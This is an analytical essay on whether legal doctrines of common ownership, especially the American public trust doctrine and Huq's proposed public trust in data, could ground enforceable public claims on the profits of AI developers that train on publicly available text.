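# Can Legal Doctrines of Common Ownership Support Public Claims on AI Profits?

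## AI rents, public data and what counts as an enforceable collective claim

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet and books. Millions of people wrote that text, and the companies have paid hardly any of them for it. The argument that everyone should share in the earnings from these models because everyone wrote the material now appears in newspapers, law reviews and bills.

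In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, US senator Bernie Sanders argues that "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." He wants a bill that would move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, and OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund. A legislature can create such a fund, within constitutional limits, even if nobody owed the public anything beforehand. But Sanders also calls the training material stolen and says it is time to "reclaim" it, which implies that it already belonged to the public. On that stronger reading, the public has a right today, and a judge could order a company to pay without waiting for Congress. That would be an enforceable collective claim, meaning a right to payment, held by or for a group, that a court will order a firm or a government to honor.

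### What there would be to share

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, define economic rent as a return above what is necessary to induce an activity. They distinguish it from the normal return to capital, which is the risk-adjusted return that investors require. Economists favor taxing rent because people continue the activity even when the rent is taxed away. AI rents are the part of AI firms' returns that exceeds the competitive cost of the labor, computing and capital they use.

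Suppose an AI developer has sales of $100 million a year and spends $70 million on staff, electricity and the wear on its chips, so its accounts show a profit of $30 million. Its investors put in $200 million and could have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere at the same risk, so $20 million of that profit is the return needed to keep their money in the company. The other $10 million is rent. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) expresses the same idea as a ratio, the price of AI divided by its unit cost, which equals 1 under competition and rises above 1 under monopoly. With that $20 million counted as a cost, the developer's costs are $90 million and its ratio is about 1.11. If a rival forces prices down until sales bring in only $90 million, the developer still reports a $20 million profit but earns no rent.

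Reported profit can also be based on inaccurate costs. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, put the useful life of specialized AI chips at one to three years, while companies spread the cost over five to six. Suppose the developer's $70 million in costs includes $10 million a year for chips that cost $60 million and are assumed to last six years. If the chips last only three, they cost $20 million a year, and the entire rent resulted from the accounting assumption.

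High returns can also be a reward for taking risk. Suppose the investors backed two such developers at $200 million each and one failed. The survivor's $30 million is now the yearly return on $400 million, or 7.5 percent, which is less than they could have earned elsewhere. Anyone who looks only at the survivor will see rent. Korinek and Lockwood call such income quasi-rent, a return on earlier investment that only looks like a surplus afterwards, and they concede that the two are hard to tell apart. A government that takes quasi-rent discourages the next investor. Goldstein and Salib (2026) go further and argue in the *Minnesota Law Review* that some market power might be good in AI, since the industry innovates so much with only a few players. Their argument supports letting a winner keep high returns for a while, but not once the investment has paid for itself.

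A share price measures rent even less directly. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon on its first day of trading and roughly $1.75 trillion at the close. Its valuation fell by about $260 billion in an afternoon, with no change in what the company earned. The price reflects investors' guesses about all future income, including normal returns. Anyone who bought at the close has also already paid for any rents the market expects, so a later claim on those rents would fall partly on people who never gained from them.

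### Whether AI developers earn rents now

There is no good evidence that the companies that build AI models earn rents today. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss above $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic went from an operating profit to an operating loss. But accounts are weak evidence for or against rents, because a company that spends heavily on its next model books the cost long before the income.

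Prices and turnover among developers are more informative about rents. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* estimates that the price of language models of a given quality fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. That alone does not rule out rents, since costs may have fallen just as fast. The better evidence against rents is that the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from 2 to 8 in about three years, and that a developer usually keeps such a position for only a few months. Firms that lose their lead that quickly have trouble charging much above cost.

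The OECD still describes the AI market as highly oligopolistic, but it is more concerned about the chips and cloud computing that AI companies depend on. Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for AI chips in 2023, and three companies had 74 percent of cloud computing. High market shares don't prove that companies earn rents, but if there are large rents in the AI business at present, they seem more likely to be in chips and cloud services. This complicates the public's claim, because a chip seller earns its margin whether or not it copied anyone's writing, and the company that did the copying may have no rent to hand over.

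In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of using a model toward the cost of running it, because the leading models are similar and customers can easily switch. They think lasting profit will come from the products built on top of models, once a customer's staff, records and habits depend on one supplier's AI agents. A company in that position would earn rents, but they would come from its customers' difficulty in leaving, and it would be much harder to say how much the public's writing contributed to them.

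The strongest opposing view, which Williams (2026) takes in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, is that the training material accounts for most of the models' value and the work inside the companies is incidental by comparison. Williams relies on an estimate by Kandpal and Raffel that paying people to write the training material would cost more than everything else in the model combined. The estimate may well be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. It would cost a bakery a fortune to replace the air in its ovens, but air explains none of its profit because every other bakery has air too. Williams notes that the AI companies all draw on the same basic collections, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. When every rival gets an input for free, competition tends to pass the saving on to customers. So the public may already be receiving much of the value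 of its writing as cheap or free AI, although the people who gain as users are not always the ones who lost work as writers.

Korinek and Lockwood list datasets that nobody else can replicate among the possible sources of rent, much like well-placed land. Old copies of the web may become such datasets as more sites block automated copying. But Goldstein and Salib argue that developers now compete less over who has the most text than over who builds the best virtual environments for models to practice in.

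Even if a company clearly earned rents, its AI rents would be hard to assess if AI were only part of its business. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the electricity used for ordinary search results counts as AI-related, since searches indirectly generate training data. Splitting Google's returns into AI and non-AI parts would raise the same question for every building, chip and engineer shared between them.

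### Three things people call public data

In debates over AI training, "public data" can mean at least three things. In its narrow and most useful sense, it means data that anyone can reach online. It can also mean the public domain, a legal category of works and facts that anyone may copy because no one has an exclusive right to them. Finally, it can mean government-owned records, which are the files, maps, measurements and reports that a public body holds.

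Data can be called public because anyone can reach it online, because it is free of copyright, or because it is a government record. These categories overlap, but they are not the same. A novel on a pirate website is available online but still in copyright. A book from 1850 that sits unscanned in one library is in the public domain, but no one can read it online. A tax return is a government record, but it should be neither available online nor free to copy. A weather report by a US federal agency is usually public in all three senses, partly because US law gives no copyright to what federal employees write as part of their jobs.

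The main mistake is to treat material that anyone can reach as free for anyone to use. In *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?*, the law professor Botero Arcila identifies three kinds of legal interest in material that is openly available on the web. Copyright protects the wording of a text but generally not the facts in it. Data protection law covers personal information even after someone has posted it, and Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT on that ground in 2023. Websites also use terms of service to try to control copying of material they often didn't write. These interests belong to particular people or companies, not to the public at large, so the more private rights there are in a page, the harder it is to call the page a public resource in Sanders's sense.

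### What "it belongs to everyone" can mean

Private property is the easy case, in which a person or firm owns the thing and can keep others out. "It belongs to everyone" usually means that the thing is not private. It could then be open access, common property or state property, and who gets paid differs greatly among the three.

Under open access, no one owns the resource and no one can be kept from using it. Common property belongs to a defined group that can exclude others and set terms of use. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces much of the confusion between the two to the ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons" described an open-access pasture that anyone could overgraze. The political economist Elinor Ostrom later studied real irrigation systems, fisheries and alpine meadows, and found that many had lasted for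 centuries because a defined community made rules and enforced them.

A group can charge for a resource if it can exclude people from it. Members of a fishing village, for example, may fine an outsider who drops a net in their bay. If the world's writing is open access, as air is, an AI company is as free to use it as a schoolchild is, and no one can charge the company even if everyone is said to own the writing. A commons of the kind Ostrom described would support a charge, but it needs a boundary between members and outsiders. "Everyone" has no such boundary, because it includes the company's own staff and shareholders.

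Free software comes closest to an enforceable commons of text. Its best-known license, the GPL, lets anyone use and change a program, provided that any modified versions they release carry the same terms. Williams rightly calls the design brilliant, but it relies on private property, because each programmer owns a copyright and can refuse permission to people who break the condition. Enforcing the license secures more free software rather than money.

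A collective claim has the clearest claimant when the state owns the resource. Sanders compares AI's raw material to oil and points to the public funds that Norway and Alaska built from their oil. Norway's government owned the oil under its seabed before any company pumped it, and Alaska's owned the land above its largest oil field, so each could set a price in advance. No government holds that kind of title to the sentences its citizens write, and most people would be alarmed if one did.

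Williams's comparison with the English commons has the same problem. Williams borrows a definition of commons as "things that no one owns and are shared by everyone," yet describes English common land as the property of a local lord, over which villagers had rights to graze animals and gather firewood. Villagers lost those rights when landowners fenced off the land, roughly between 1600 and 1800, whereas training a model leaves the original text where it was, as Williams grants. The harm Williams stresses is to the people who look after shared knowledge, such as the editors and software maintainers who now have to sort through many poor machine-made submissions. Garrido-Merchán similarly argues that copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but that the work of checking, storing and documenting it can run short. That would be a decent argument for making AI companies pay toward upkeep, but a claim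 to a share of their returns is different and much larger.

### Three works and five questions

Claims over writing used to train AI depend heavily on the details of each work. The work might be a novel still in copyright that a developer copied from a pirate site, a long forum answer whose author neither wanted nor received payment, or an encyclopedia whose copyright has expired, such as the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Authors may also want different things. The Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* separates consent, payment and credit as grievances, and contrasts writers who want to sell their work with contributors to projects like Wikipedia who want it to circulate freely. Free material can weaken the bargaining position of people with something to sell.

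Any legal doctrine that might turn the public's grievance into an order to pay has to get past five questions.

1. Who holds the right? For the novel it is the author or the publisher. For the forum post it is normally the writer, though Reddit, for one, requires commercial users of its data feed to make a separate agreement, so any fee goes to the company that runs the forum. For the encyclopedia there is no one. A claim on behalf of all three needs a representative, presumably a government, and the writers live all over the world while Sanders's fund would pay Americans.

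2. Does the doctrine cover this kind of thing? Judges worked out many of the older rules for rivers, land and money. Text differs from all of them in that a copy leaves the original intact, and a doctrine that protects a shoreline may have no grip on an encyclopedia.

3. What duty did the firm breach? Copying a novel from a pirate site is the plainest candidate. With the forum post it may come down to the site's terms, or in the European Union to whether the rights holder opted out of automated copying, which the law otherwise allows. Copying the encyclopedia breaches nothing, since permission to copy is exactly what the end of copyright gives everybody. The text with the best claim to belong to everyone is therefore the one whose use is hardest to call a wrong.

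4. Does the remedy reach returns? A court can order a firm to stop, to make good a loss, or to hand over its gain from a wrong, which lawyers call disgorgement. The forum writer lost almost nothing, so only disgorgement would be worth much. Even then the shares are tiny. Faivre and Cen give 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as the training text of Meta's Llama 3 model. If $10 billion of rent existed and a court divided it evenly by token, a 300-token post would earn 20 cents, a typical novel about $87, and an encyclopedia of 40 million words about $35,000, with nobody to send it to. Actual payments have followed the breach instead. In a case that book authors brought against Anthropic, the court held that training on the books was fair use, an American exception that permits some copying without consent. The company still paid about $1.5 billion to settle over pirated copies,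 and that money was for rights holders.

5. Does higher law allow it? A state court may find a right, a breach and a sum, and still have to dismiss the case because federal law displaces the state rule, an effect known as preemption. Copyright is federal law in the United States, and it already fixes who may object to copying a novel and when that right ends. A state that charged for use of the encyclopedia would be putting a price on something Congress had left free.

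## The public trust doctrine as courts apply it

Under the public trust doctrine, a state holds certain resources, above all navigable waters, for its people and may not freely give them away. Claims on behalf of everyone usually run into trouble over who can bring them, but the doctrine addresses this by making the state the trustee and the public the beneficiary. American judges developed the doctrine in disputes over oysters, a harbor and a salt lake. When the public won these disputes, it gained access or control, but hardly ever money.

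### Roman shores and New Jersey oysters

Judges often begin with Justinian's *Institutes*, a Roman law textbook from 533 that lists the air, running water, the sea and the seashore as common to everyone. *Why Liberating the Public Trust Doctrine Is Bad for the Public* (Huffman, 2015) argues that "common" only meant free for the taking. Under another Roman rule, a person who built an island on piles in the sea owned it. On that reading, the Roman sea was open to everyone, and nobody could have charged fishermen for using it.

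Blumm and Schwartz (2021), in *The Public Trust Doctrine Fifty Years After Sax*, answer with newer research on Roman law. Rich Romans could build villas on the shore, but they could not keep fishermen from reaching the sea, and the state kept an interest in the land. This supports an old public right of access, but it doesn't show that the Roman state was a trustee, and Blumm and Schwartz concede that the evidence on that point is unclear.

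The first important American case was the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Arnold v. Mundy* (1821). Arnold had planted oysters in the bed of the Raritan River and staked off the spot, and he sued Mundy for taking them. Arnold traced his title to a grant of land from King Charles II to his brother, the Duke of York. Chief Justice Kirkpatrick ruled against Arnold. He reasoned that the king had held tidal rivers for the use of the people and could not make them anyone's private property, and that the Revolution passed them to the people of New Jersey. Kirkpatrick added that the legislature could let private parties improve the waters and reward them with "reasonable tolls, rents, profits or exclusive enjoyments," as long as it did not give up the common right altogether.

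The U.S. Supreme Court took up the same royal title in *Martin v. Waddell* (1842), a dispute over a hundred acres under Raritan Bay. Chief Justice Taney held that at the Revolution the people of each state became the owners of its navigable waters and the soil beneath them, for their common use. Yet the winner, Huffman points out, claimed an exclusive right to gather oysters, under an 1824 New Jersey law that granted oyster beds in return for payments to the state. Huffman sees a contradiction between that exclusive right and common use, and he may be right. The case is still encouraging for those seeking public revenue, because a state that owns a resource for its people can evidently rent it out. But New Jersey did so by passing a law that set the terms in advance.

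### The Chicago harbor

In 1869 the Illinois legislature gave the Illinois Central Railroad the bed of Lake Michigan for a mile out from its tracks in Chicago. The grant covered more than a thousand acres, about the area of all the merchandise docks along the Thames in London. The railroad could not sell the land or obstruct the harbor, and it had to pay the state at least 7 percent of its gross receipts from the land, the same rate it paid on its other business. Four years later a new legislature repealed the grant.

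The railroad argued that the repeal came too late. Since *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the U.S. Supreme Court had held that a state cannot take back land it has already granted, because the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. The Court decided the dispute in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), which lawyers on all sides treat as the doctrine's leading case. Only seven justices took part, because the chief justice had been a lawyer in the case and another justice owned stock in the railroad.

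Justice Stephen Field wrote for a bare majority of four. He reasoned that Illinois owned the lakebed but held it in trust so that its people could sail, trade and fish on the water above. The state could therefore grant parcels for wharves and piers, which help people use the water, and other parcels whose loss would not substantially harm the public's interest in the rest. But it could not give up control of an entire harbor, any more than it could give up its police powers. Such a grant was always revocable, so the repeal was valid. Field admitted that he could cite no earlier case striking down a grant of this kind, and said he believed this was because no great city's harbor had ever passed to a private company.

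Justice Shiras, writing for the three dissenters, thought the distinction made little sense. He argued that if a legislature may grant a small parcel of lakebed, it may also decide how much to grant. The act already barred the railroad from interfering with navigation, and the courts could step in if it tried.

The railroad fared better than Field's opinion suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court let it keep its tracks, and its piers if they did not extend past the point ships needed to reach. In 1902 the Court accepted a finding that they didn't. The decree required the railroad to pay court costs but not to hand over any earnings. Field also thought that a state canceling such a grant might owe the company something for its improvements.

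The canceled deal had also promised the public 7 percent of the income. Kearney and Merrill (2004), in *The Origins of the American Public Trust Doctrine*, found that this share helps explain why legislators from outside Chicago preferred the railroad's bill to the city's, which offered their districts nothing. The payments didn't save the grant, because Field objected to the state's loss of control. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the doctrine to secure a revenue share.

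### Mono Lake

The doctrine's other landmark case is the Supreme Court of California's *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983). In 1940 a state agency had let Los Angeles take almost all the water from four of the five streams that feed Mono Lake, a salt lake near Yosemite. The agency regretted the damage to the scenery but believed it had no choice, because state law ranked household water as the highest use. By 1979 the lake had shrunk from 85 square miles to about 60, and coyotes could walk to what had been an island and eat the gull chicks.

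The judges had to reconcile the public trust with California's system of water rights, on which cities and farms had relied since the gold rush. They held that the state keeps a continuing power to supervise its navigable waters and the streams that feed them, so nobody acquires a permanent right to divert water in a way that harms the trust. The state may still approve harmful diversions, because much of California would be uninhabitable without them, but it must first consider the harm and avoid or reduce it as far as feasible. Since no one had done that for Mono Lake, the court said the city's rights should be reconsidered.

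The reconsideration took until 1994, when the state's water board cut the diversions so that the lake could rise. By then the legislature had set aside money to help Los Angeles replace the water, so here public funds went to the user of the trust resource.

### What a court can order

In an ordinary trust, a trustee manages property, called the trust corpus, for beneficiaries who can sue if the trustee wastes it. In a public trust, the corpus is mainly water and the land under it, and the state must look after it. A private company must not obstruct or damage the corpus and must pay whatever it agreed to pay, but making money from the water doesn't make it a trustee.

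The usual remedies follow from that arrangement. A court can cancel a transfer. In *Scott v. Chicago Park District* (1976), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a law that conveyed 194.6 acres of lakebed to U.S. Steel for $19,460, or $100 an acre. The company said its expanded plant would create jobs, but the court found that benefit too remote and did not ask for a better price. A court can also order access, as New Jersey's has done for beaches, or send a decision back for review, as in the Mono Lake case. Each remedy gives the public back the use of a resource or a say over it.

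### Where money changes hands

Public trust property does produce income. Field's opinion quotes an earlier judge as saying that states had to parcel out shellfish beds to particular operators and spend the rent for the benefit of the whole people. Beach fees are a modern equivalent. In 1972 New Jersey's supreme court held that towns may charge reasonable fees for their beaches but not charge outsiders more than residents.

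Leases are also easier to defend than sales. The Illinois Supreme Court let Chicago rebuild Soldier Field, a football stadium on trust land, largely because the park district kept legal title. A federal judge blocked a transfer of lakebed to a nonprofit university, even though the university had accepted conditions meant to protect public access. Kearney and Merrill call the distinction between leasing and selling "rather mindless" but easy to administer. It suits a government that wants revenue, because the government can lease trust land that it could not sell.

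Charging a company after it has used a resource is harder. Montana sought back rent from the power company PPL, whose dams stood on riverbeds the state claimed to own. State courts awarded about $41 million, which resembles the payment some people now want from AI developers. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award in *PPL Montana v. Montana* (2012) because the state courts had used the wrong test for whether the rivers were navigable when Montana became a state. If they weren't, Montana had never owned the riverbeds and could not charge for them. The claim therefore depended on Montana proving ordinary title to specific land.

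States can collect much larger sums for damage. The federal Superfund law of 1980 and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 let state, federal and tribal officials sue as trustees when someone injures water, land or wildlife. The awards, called natural resource damages, cover the cost of restoring the resource and the value of what people lose in the meantime, and the trustees must spend the money on restoration. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, BP agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion in natural resource damages. This was compensation for harm to the Gulf rather than a share of profit, since the well had never gone into production.

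Courts have sometimes reached similar results without such a statute. In 1974 Ohio's supreme court allowed the state to recover from the city of Bowling Green for a fish kill. In 1997 India's Supreme Court relied on the public trust to cancel a motel company's lease beside the Beas River, and ordered the company to pay for restoring the area. Both courts based the payment on the damage, so neither award was disgorgement.

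### How far the doctrine reaches

Early cases mostly protected navigation and fishing. Some courts have since gone further. New Jersey courts extended the trust to dry sand, including some privately owned beaches, reasoning that swimmers need somewhere to rest. The Illinois Supreme Court applied it to parks, and in 1970 let neighbors sue to stop a school from being built in one, though they lost. Hawaii's supreme court extended the trust to groundwater in 2000. Some states, including Pennsylvania, have also written a public trust into their constitutions.

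New Jersey's judges sided just as firmly with the public in *City of Long Branch v. Liu* (2010). A government program had added 225 feet of sand in front of a private lot, and the owners claimed the new land, more than two acres, as theirs. The court held that it belonged to the public and saw little merit in compensating the owners for a beach that taxpayers had paid for.

Other courts have rejected or limited public trust claims. Colorado's supreme court rejected a public trust claim to the state's streams in 1979. Montana's supreme court has recognized broad public rights to recreation on rivers, but it struck down parts of a law that let visitors camp overnight and build permanent duck blinds on private riverbanks. In 2020, Oregon's supreme court declined to add the atmosphere to the trust.

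The boldest claims concern climate change. In *Juliana v. United States*, children and young adults argued that the federal government was violating the trust by letting climate change damage the sea and other resources. A federal trial judge allowed the case to proceed in 2016. In 2020 an appeals court ordered it dismissed because it thought no court could design and supervise the plan the plaintiffs wanted. The plaintiffs amended their complaint, but the appeals court ordered that dismissed too in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025.

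*Juliana* also raised the question of whether the doctrine binds the federal government. In *PPL Montana* the Supreme Court described the public trust as a matter of state law, and federal courts in Washington, D.C. relied on that remark to dismiss another climate suit, *Alec L. v. McCarthy*. Blumm and Schaffer (2015), in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine*, reply that the Court did not need to settle that question to decide *PPL Montana*. Smith (2021), in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine of Illinois Central*, reports that courts have split on the issue. Kearney and Merrill think a federal basis for the doctrine is at least arguable for navigable waters, because the federal government has final authority over navigation and Illinois received the lakebed under the terms on which it joined the Union.

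The state-law view is the safer one to plan around, but it weakens a national claim in two ways. Each state decides what the trust covers, so a victory in New Jersey would not be binding in Colorado. State law also gives way to federal law, which matters a great deal for any resource Congress already regulates.

### How often it changes the result

Regalia (2021), in *The Public Trust Doctrine and the Climate Crisis*, examined whether the doctrine has any effect in practice. Regalia's team searched sixty years of decisions from about thirty states, leaving out well-studied ones such as California, and sorted 288 water cases by how the court used the doctrine. Courts used it to change an allocation of water or otherwise protect the resource in 52 cases and to strike down legislation in 10, together about 22 percent of the total. In 99 cases the judges mentioned the doctrine without applying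 it, and in 91 they held that it did not protect the use in question.

The 22 percent figure somewhat understates the doctrine's effect, because it counts 99 cases that mention the trust only in passing. Without those, and six more in which only a dissenter raised the trust, the doctrine changed the result in about a third of cases. The survey also misses any agency that behaved better because it feared a lawsuit. On the other hand, the 62 cases in which the doctrine changed the result include some that private landowners won, such as the Montana decision on duck blinds. And none of Regalia's nine categories is an award of money, which fits the pattern of the famous cases.

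### Sax and the critics

The law professor Joseph Sax did the most to shape the modern doctrine. He argued in a 1970 article that courts should use it to protect the public from its own government. A company that wants a piece of shoreline will lobby hard for it, while the many people who would each lose a little will not. Sax therefore wanted judges to be skeptical whenever officials turned a public resource over to private interests, and he thought the same approach could work for air pollution, pesticides and strip mining. According to Mono Basin Research's *The Public Trust Doctrine at Mono Lake*, a Berkeley student influenced by Sax was the first to suggest using the doctrine to save Mono Lake.

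Huffman objects that Sax was asking judges to make law. In Huffman's account, the old public right let people keep sailing and fishing over land after it changed hands. Field's opinion added only that a state may not give away a whole harbor. Huffman argues that judges who declare broader public rights take private rights without compensation, because they treat the public's right as older than the owner's title. Huffman thinks elected legislatures should make such choices, and notes that scholars had cited Sax's article more than 900 times but courts only about three dozen times.

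Blumm and Schwartz reply that the doctrine was never as fixed as Huffman suggests. American courts extended it in the nineteenth century from tidal waters to inland rivers and lakes, and then to some streams with privately owned beds. This is a good answer on the history but a weaker one on judicial power, since a long record of judges widening a rule doesn't show that they should have.

Merrill and Kearney object to using the Chicago story as proof that legislatures can't be trusted. They studied the railroad's letters and the newspapers of the time, and concluded that the company mainly wanted to protect what it had already built on the lakefront. Legislators had respectable reasons to support the grant, including a new harbor and the revenue. Kearney and Merrill still think the railroad more likely than not used bribery, which gives Sax's suspicion some support. But they regard a permanent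 ban on selling a resource as an overreaction to one bad case, and would rather have an agency decide how much of each harbor to keep open. They also advised caution about extending the ban to water rights, forests, works of art or cyberspace, years before the law professor Aziz Huq proposed a public trust in data.

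## Whether data and knowledge can be held in public trust

### Huq's proposal

*The Public Trust in Data* (Huq, 2021) proposes that American states and cities hold their residents' personal data, meaning information that singles out one person from others, in trust for the public. The trust would first cover location records from phones, ride-hailing apps and street sensors, and might later cover data from social networks and online shops. The article appeared a year before ChatGPT and focuses on companies that track people rather than those that train language models on what people write. It is still the most developed attempt to turn the argument that everyone helped make something into a charge that a court would enforce.

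Huq's argument starts from the claim that no individual owns personal data. Huq relies on *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that nobody can copyright facts, such as the names, addresses and numbers in a phone book. If no one owns the data, no one can object as its owner when a government declares it common property, or demand compensation under the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Huq admits that this only removes an obstacle to a trust and gives no positive reason to create one.

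One argument for holding data in public trust is that its value appears only in bulk. A record of one person's drive to work is worth almost nothing, but millions of such records let a company predict traffic or set fares. Huq therefore thinks individual ownership suits data badly. Rivers, groundwater and beaches are also hard to divide, and courts have placed all of them in public trust.

Huq then argues that users together made the valuable pool of data. The philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a person who works on something unowned, by picking apples or plowing a field, comes to own it. Huq applies this to everyone whose posts, searches and journeys fill the pool. On that view, they own the pool collectively, and a fee on the companies that use it would be their return.

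A state legislature or city council would set up the trust by law. The government would become the legal owner of the data, and the public would be the beneficial owner, entitled to the benefit from it. The data would stay on the companies' servers, so officials would gain no new way to spy on people. Companies could use the data commercially if they paid a user fee or a share of their profits, and the trust would have to spend that money for the general benefit of residents. The law could also forbid particular uses, such as training facial recognition systems on street images.

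A data trustee, perhaps the state attorney general, would enforce the trust. The trustee could ask a court to stop a misuse, demand an account of how a company used the data, take data back or seek fines. The trust would also bind the government, so residents could sue it for handing the data to a favored company on easy terms.

Huq does not expect judges to find a public trust in data in existing law, and nobody could enforce one against a company today. Huq thinks cities are the most likely to act because Congress is gridlocked. New York City has required ride-hailing companies to hand over trip records since 2019, though Huq concedes that the rule does not give the city title to the records.

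A legislature willing to pass such a law could impose a fee instead. Huq replies that a trust combines fees, restrictions and court supervision in one law and constrains later officials. Combining them is a real advantage, but it is doubtful that a trust created only by ordinance would constrain later officials, because the next city council can repeal it. By contrast, Illinois could cancel its harbor grant to the railroad because the U.S. Supreme Court treated the trust as a limit on the legislature itself.

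### How the argument fares with training text

Most text used to train language models has an owner. American copyright begins as soon as someone writes down an original sentence, so the author of a forum answer owns its wording without registering anything, though under *Feist* no one owns the facts in it. A state that declared itself the legal owner of its residents' novels would therefore face the takings objection that Huq expects to avoid, and would also conflict with federal copyright law.

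*Feist* is awkward for public claims even on data that nobody owns. Feist published regional phone books and offered to pay Rural, a small telephone company, for its listings. Rural refused, and Feist copied more than a thousand of them anyway. It won the case and owed nothing, because nobody owned the listings. If the facts in training data are like the listings in a phone book, an AI company would owe nothing for using them either.

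The Court also refused to reward Rural simply for its work in compiling the directory, which is a problem for Huq's appeal to Locke. Huq needs *Feist* to show that no individual or company has title to the data, and Locke to show that the crowd does. But if labor on a collection of facts earns one compiler no title, it is hard to see how it earns one for millions of people who weren't trying to compile anything. Huq could fairly reply that Locke supplies a moral reason for a new law, while *Feist* only describes existing law, but then the public's title begins only when the legislature acts.

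The moral argument from common labor fits writing better than it fits location data, because people put work into a long forum answer but not into being tracked. But they work separately, and under ordinary law each writer already owns what he or she writes. The link to labor is weaker still for old books, since the people who wrote the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* are dead and the present residents of Illinois did none of the work.

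The point about aggregation carries over best. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) observe in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that a person who threatened to withhold their data from a developer would have effectively no bargaining power, because a few data points make little difference to a model. The public would therefore have to bargain as a group.

I'm not sure the group should be a city, though. Records of car journeys in Chicago are a complete set for a company that runs cars there, and records from Denver are no substitute. But text written by Chicagoans is a small part of a worldwide collection, and an AI developer could leave it out with little loss. Huq expects companies to accept the rules of New York or Los Angeles because they can't afford to leave, and that seems right for a ride-hailing company. A city could instead threaten to cut an AI developer off from local customers,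 but it would then be charging for access to its market, much as a tax does.

### Can a state be trustee of what it never owned?

An ordinary trust begins when an owner transfers property to a trustee. States received title to their navigable waters when they became states, but no state ever received title to its residents' data.

Huq proposes that the legislature declare title to the data. The nearest precedent is wildlife law, and Huq cites *Geer v. Connecticut* (1896), in which the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a state held the wild game within its borders for its people. But the Court overruled *Geer* in *Hughes v. Oklahoma* (1979) and treated state ownership of wild animals as a legal fiction. States continued to license hunters, because licensing had never required them to own the animals. Likewise, a state that wants to charge for the use of data may do better to regulate the data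 than to claim ownership of it.

The companies may also have stronger property rights in the data than Huq allows. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Court held that test data a pesticide maker had kept secret could be property protected by the Takings Clause. A social network could make the same claim about its private logs, but not about web pages that anyone can read.

Huq also relies on ownership to answer free-speech objections. The Court has struck down a Vermont law that limited who could use pharmacy records for marketing, but states have more freedom to choose who gets their own records. Huq therefore expects a state to defeat these objections more easily if it owns the data than if it only regulates it. Judges would probably be suspicious of this argument, because the First Amendment would offer little protection if a state could avoid it by declaring that it owned the information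 it wanted to control.

Government-owned records are different because the state does hold them. Huq mentions the Silicon Valley Regional Data Trust, hosted by Santa Clara County, which combines data from schools, benefits agencies and child protection bureaus for research. Suppose a state gave one AI company exclusive and permanent use of its land surveys and court archives. A resident could then argue, much as Illinois did about its harbor, that the legislature had given up control of something it held for everyone. The argument might fail, but not because the state had never owned the records. It would also apply to only a small part of the data that language models train on.

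### A resource that copying does not use up

Oysters and lake water are rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves less for others. Data is nonrivalrous, because copying it leaves the original unchanged. Trustees normally protect property from waste, so one might ask what a trustee of data would have to do.

Huq replies that courts put assets in trust because they fear that exclusively private use will spoil them, whether or not the assets can run out. This reply has some merit. The railroad would not have used up the Chicago harbor, and Justice Field objected to its control over who could dock there. A company that alone holds a huge body of information can have similar control. Google's store of email and searches is a plausible example, as is the kind of platform data Huq has in mind. But the reply is much weaker for public data, because a developer that copies a web page gains no power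 to keep anyone else away from the page.

Huq also argues that society, rather than the data, is at risk of spoiling, because concentrated data harms equality and democracy. That may be true, but the same argument would justify a public trust in almost anything that makes a few companies powerful, including banks and newspapers, and judges would have no obvious way to limit the doctrine.

A narrower claim of spoilage is easier to defend. Chan and colleagues expect AI to damage the digital commons, their term for humanity's shared cultural and intellectual work in digital form. They point out that poor machine-written text burdens the commons, and that people who get answers from a chatbot stop visiting the sites where others wrote those answers, so sites such as Stack Exchange lose advertising income and contributors.

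The size of a fee should depend on the reason for it. As with a beach town's fee, wear like this would justify charging AI companies for upkeep, but not taking a share of their AI rents. A trustee's main duty is usually to keep the resource open, so a high fee on something that costs nothing to share would work against the trust's purpose by keeping out people whose use harms nobody.

### Something people made

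Courts developed the doctrine for things that existed before anyone invested in them, whereas people made every word of the training data. Huq answers that this difference is easy to exaggerate. Human effort also produced much of the value of a strip of lakebed, which is valuable because there is a city next to it. Huq adds that the ordinary social life people now conduct on networks is itself a kind of natural phenomenon.

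The second point stretches "natural" a long way, but courts have already gone further than Huq needs. Illinois courts applied the trust to city parks, and New Jersey courts applied it to a beach that a government program had built with pumped sand. It didn't matter in those cases that people had made the resource, because a public body had paid for it or already held it. So the objection that people made the data is weaker than it looks, and it depends mostly on the separate objection about title.

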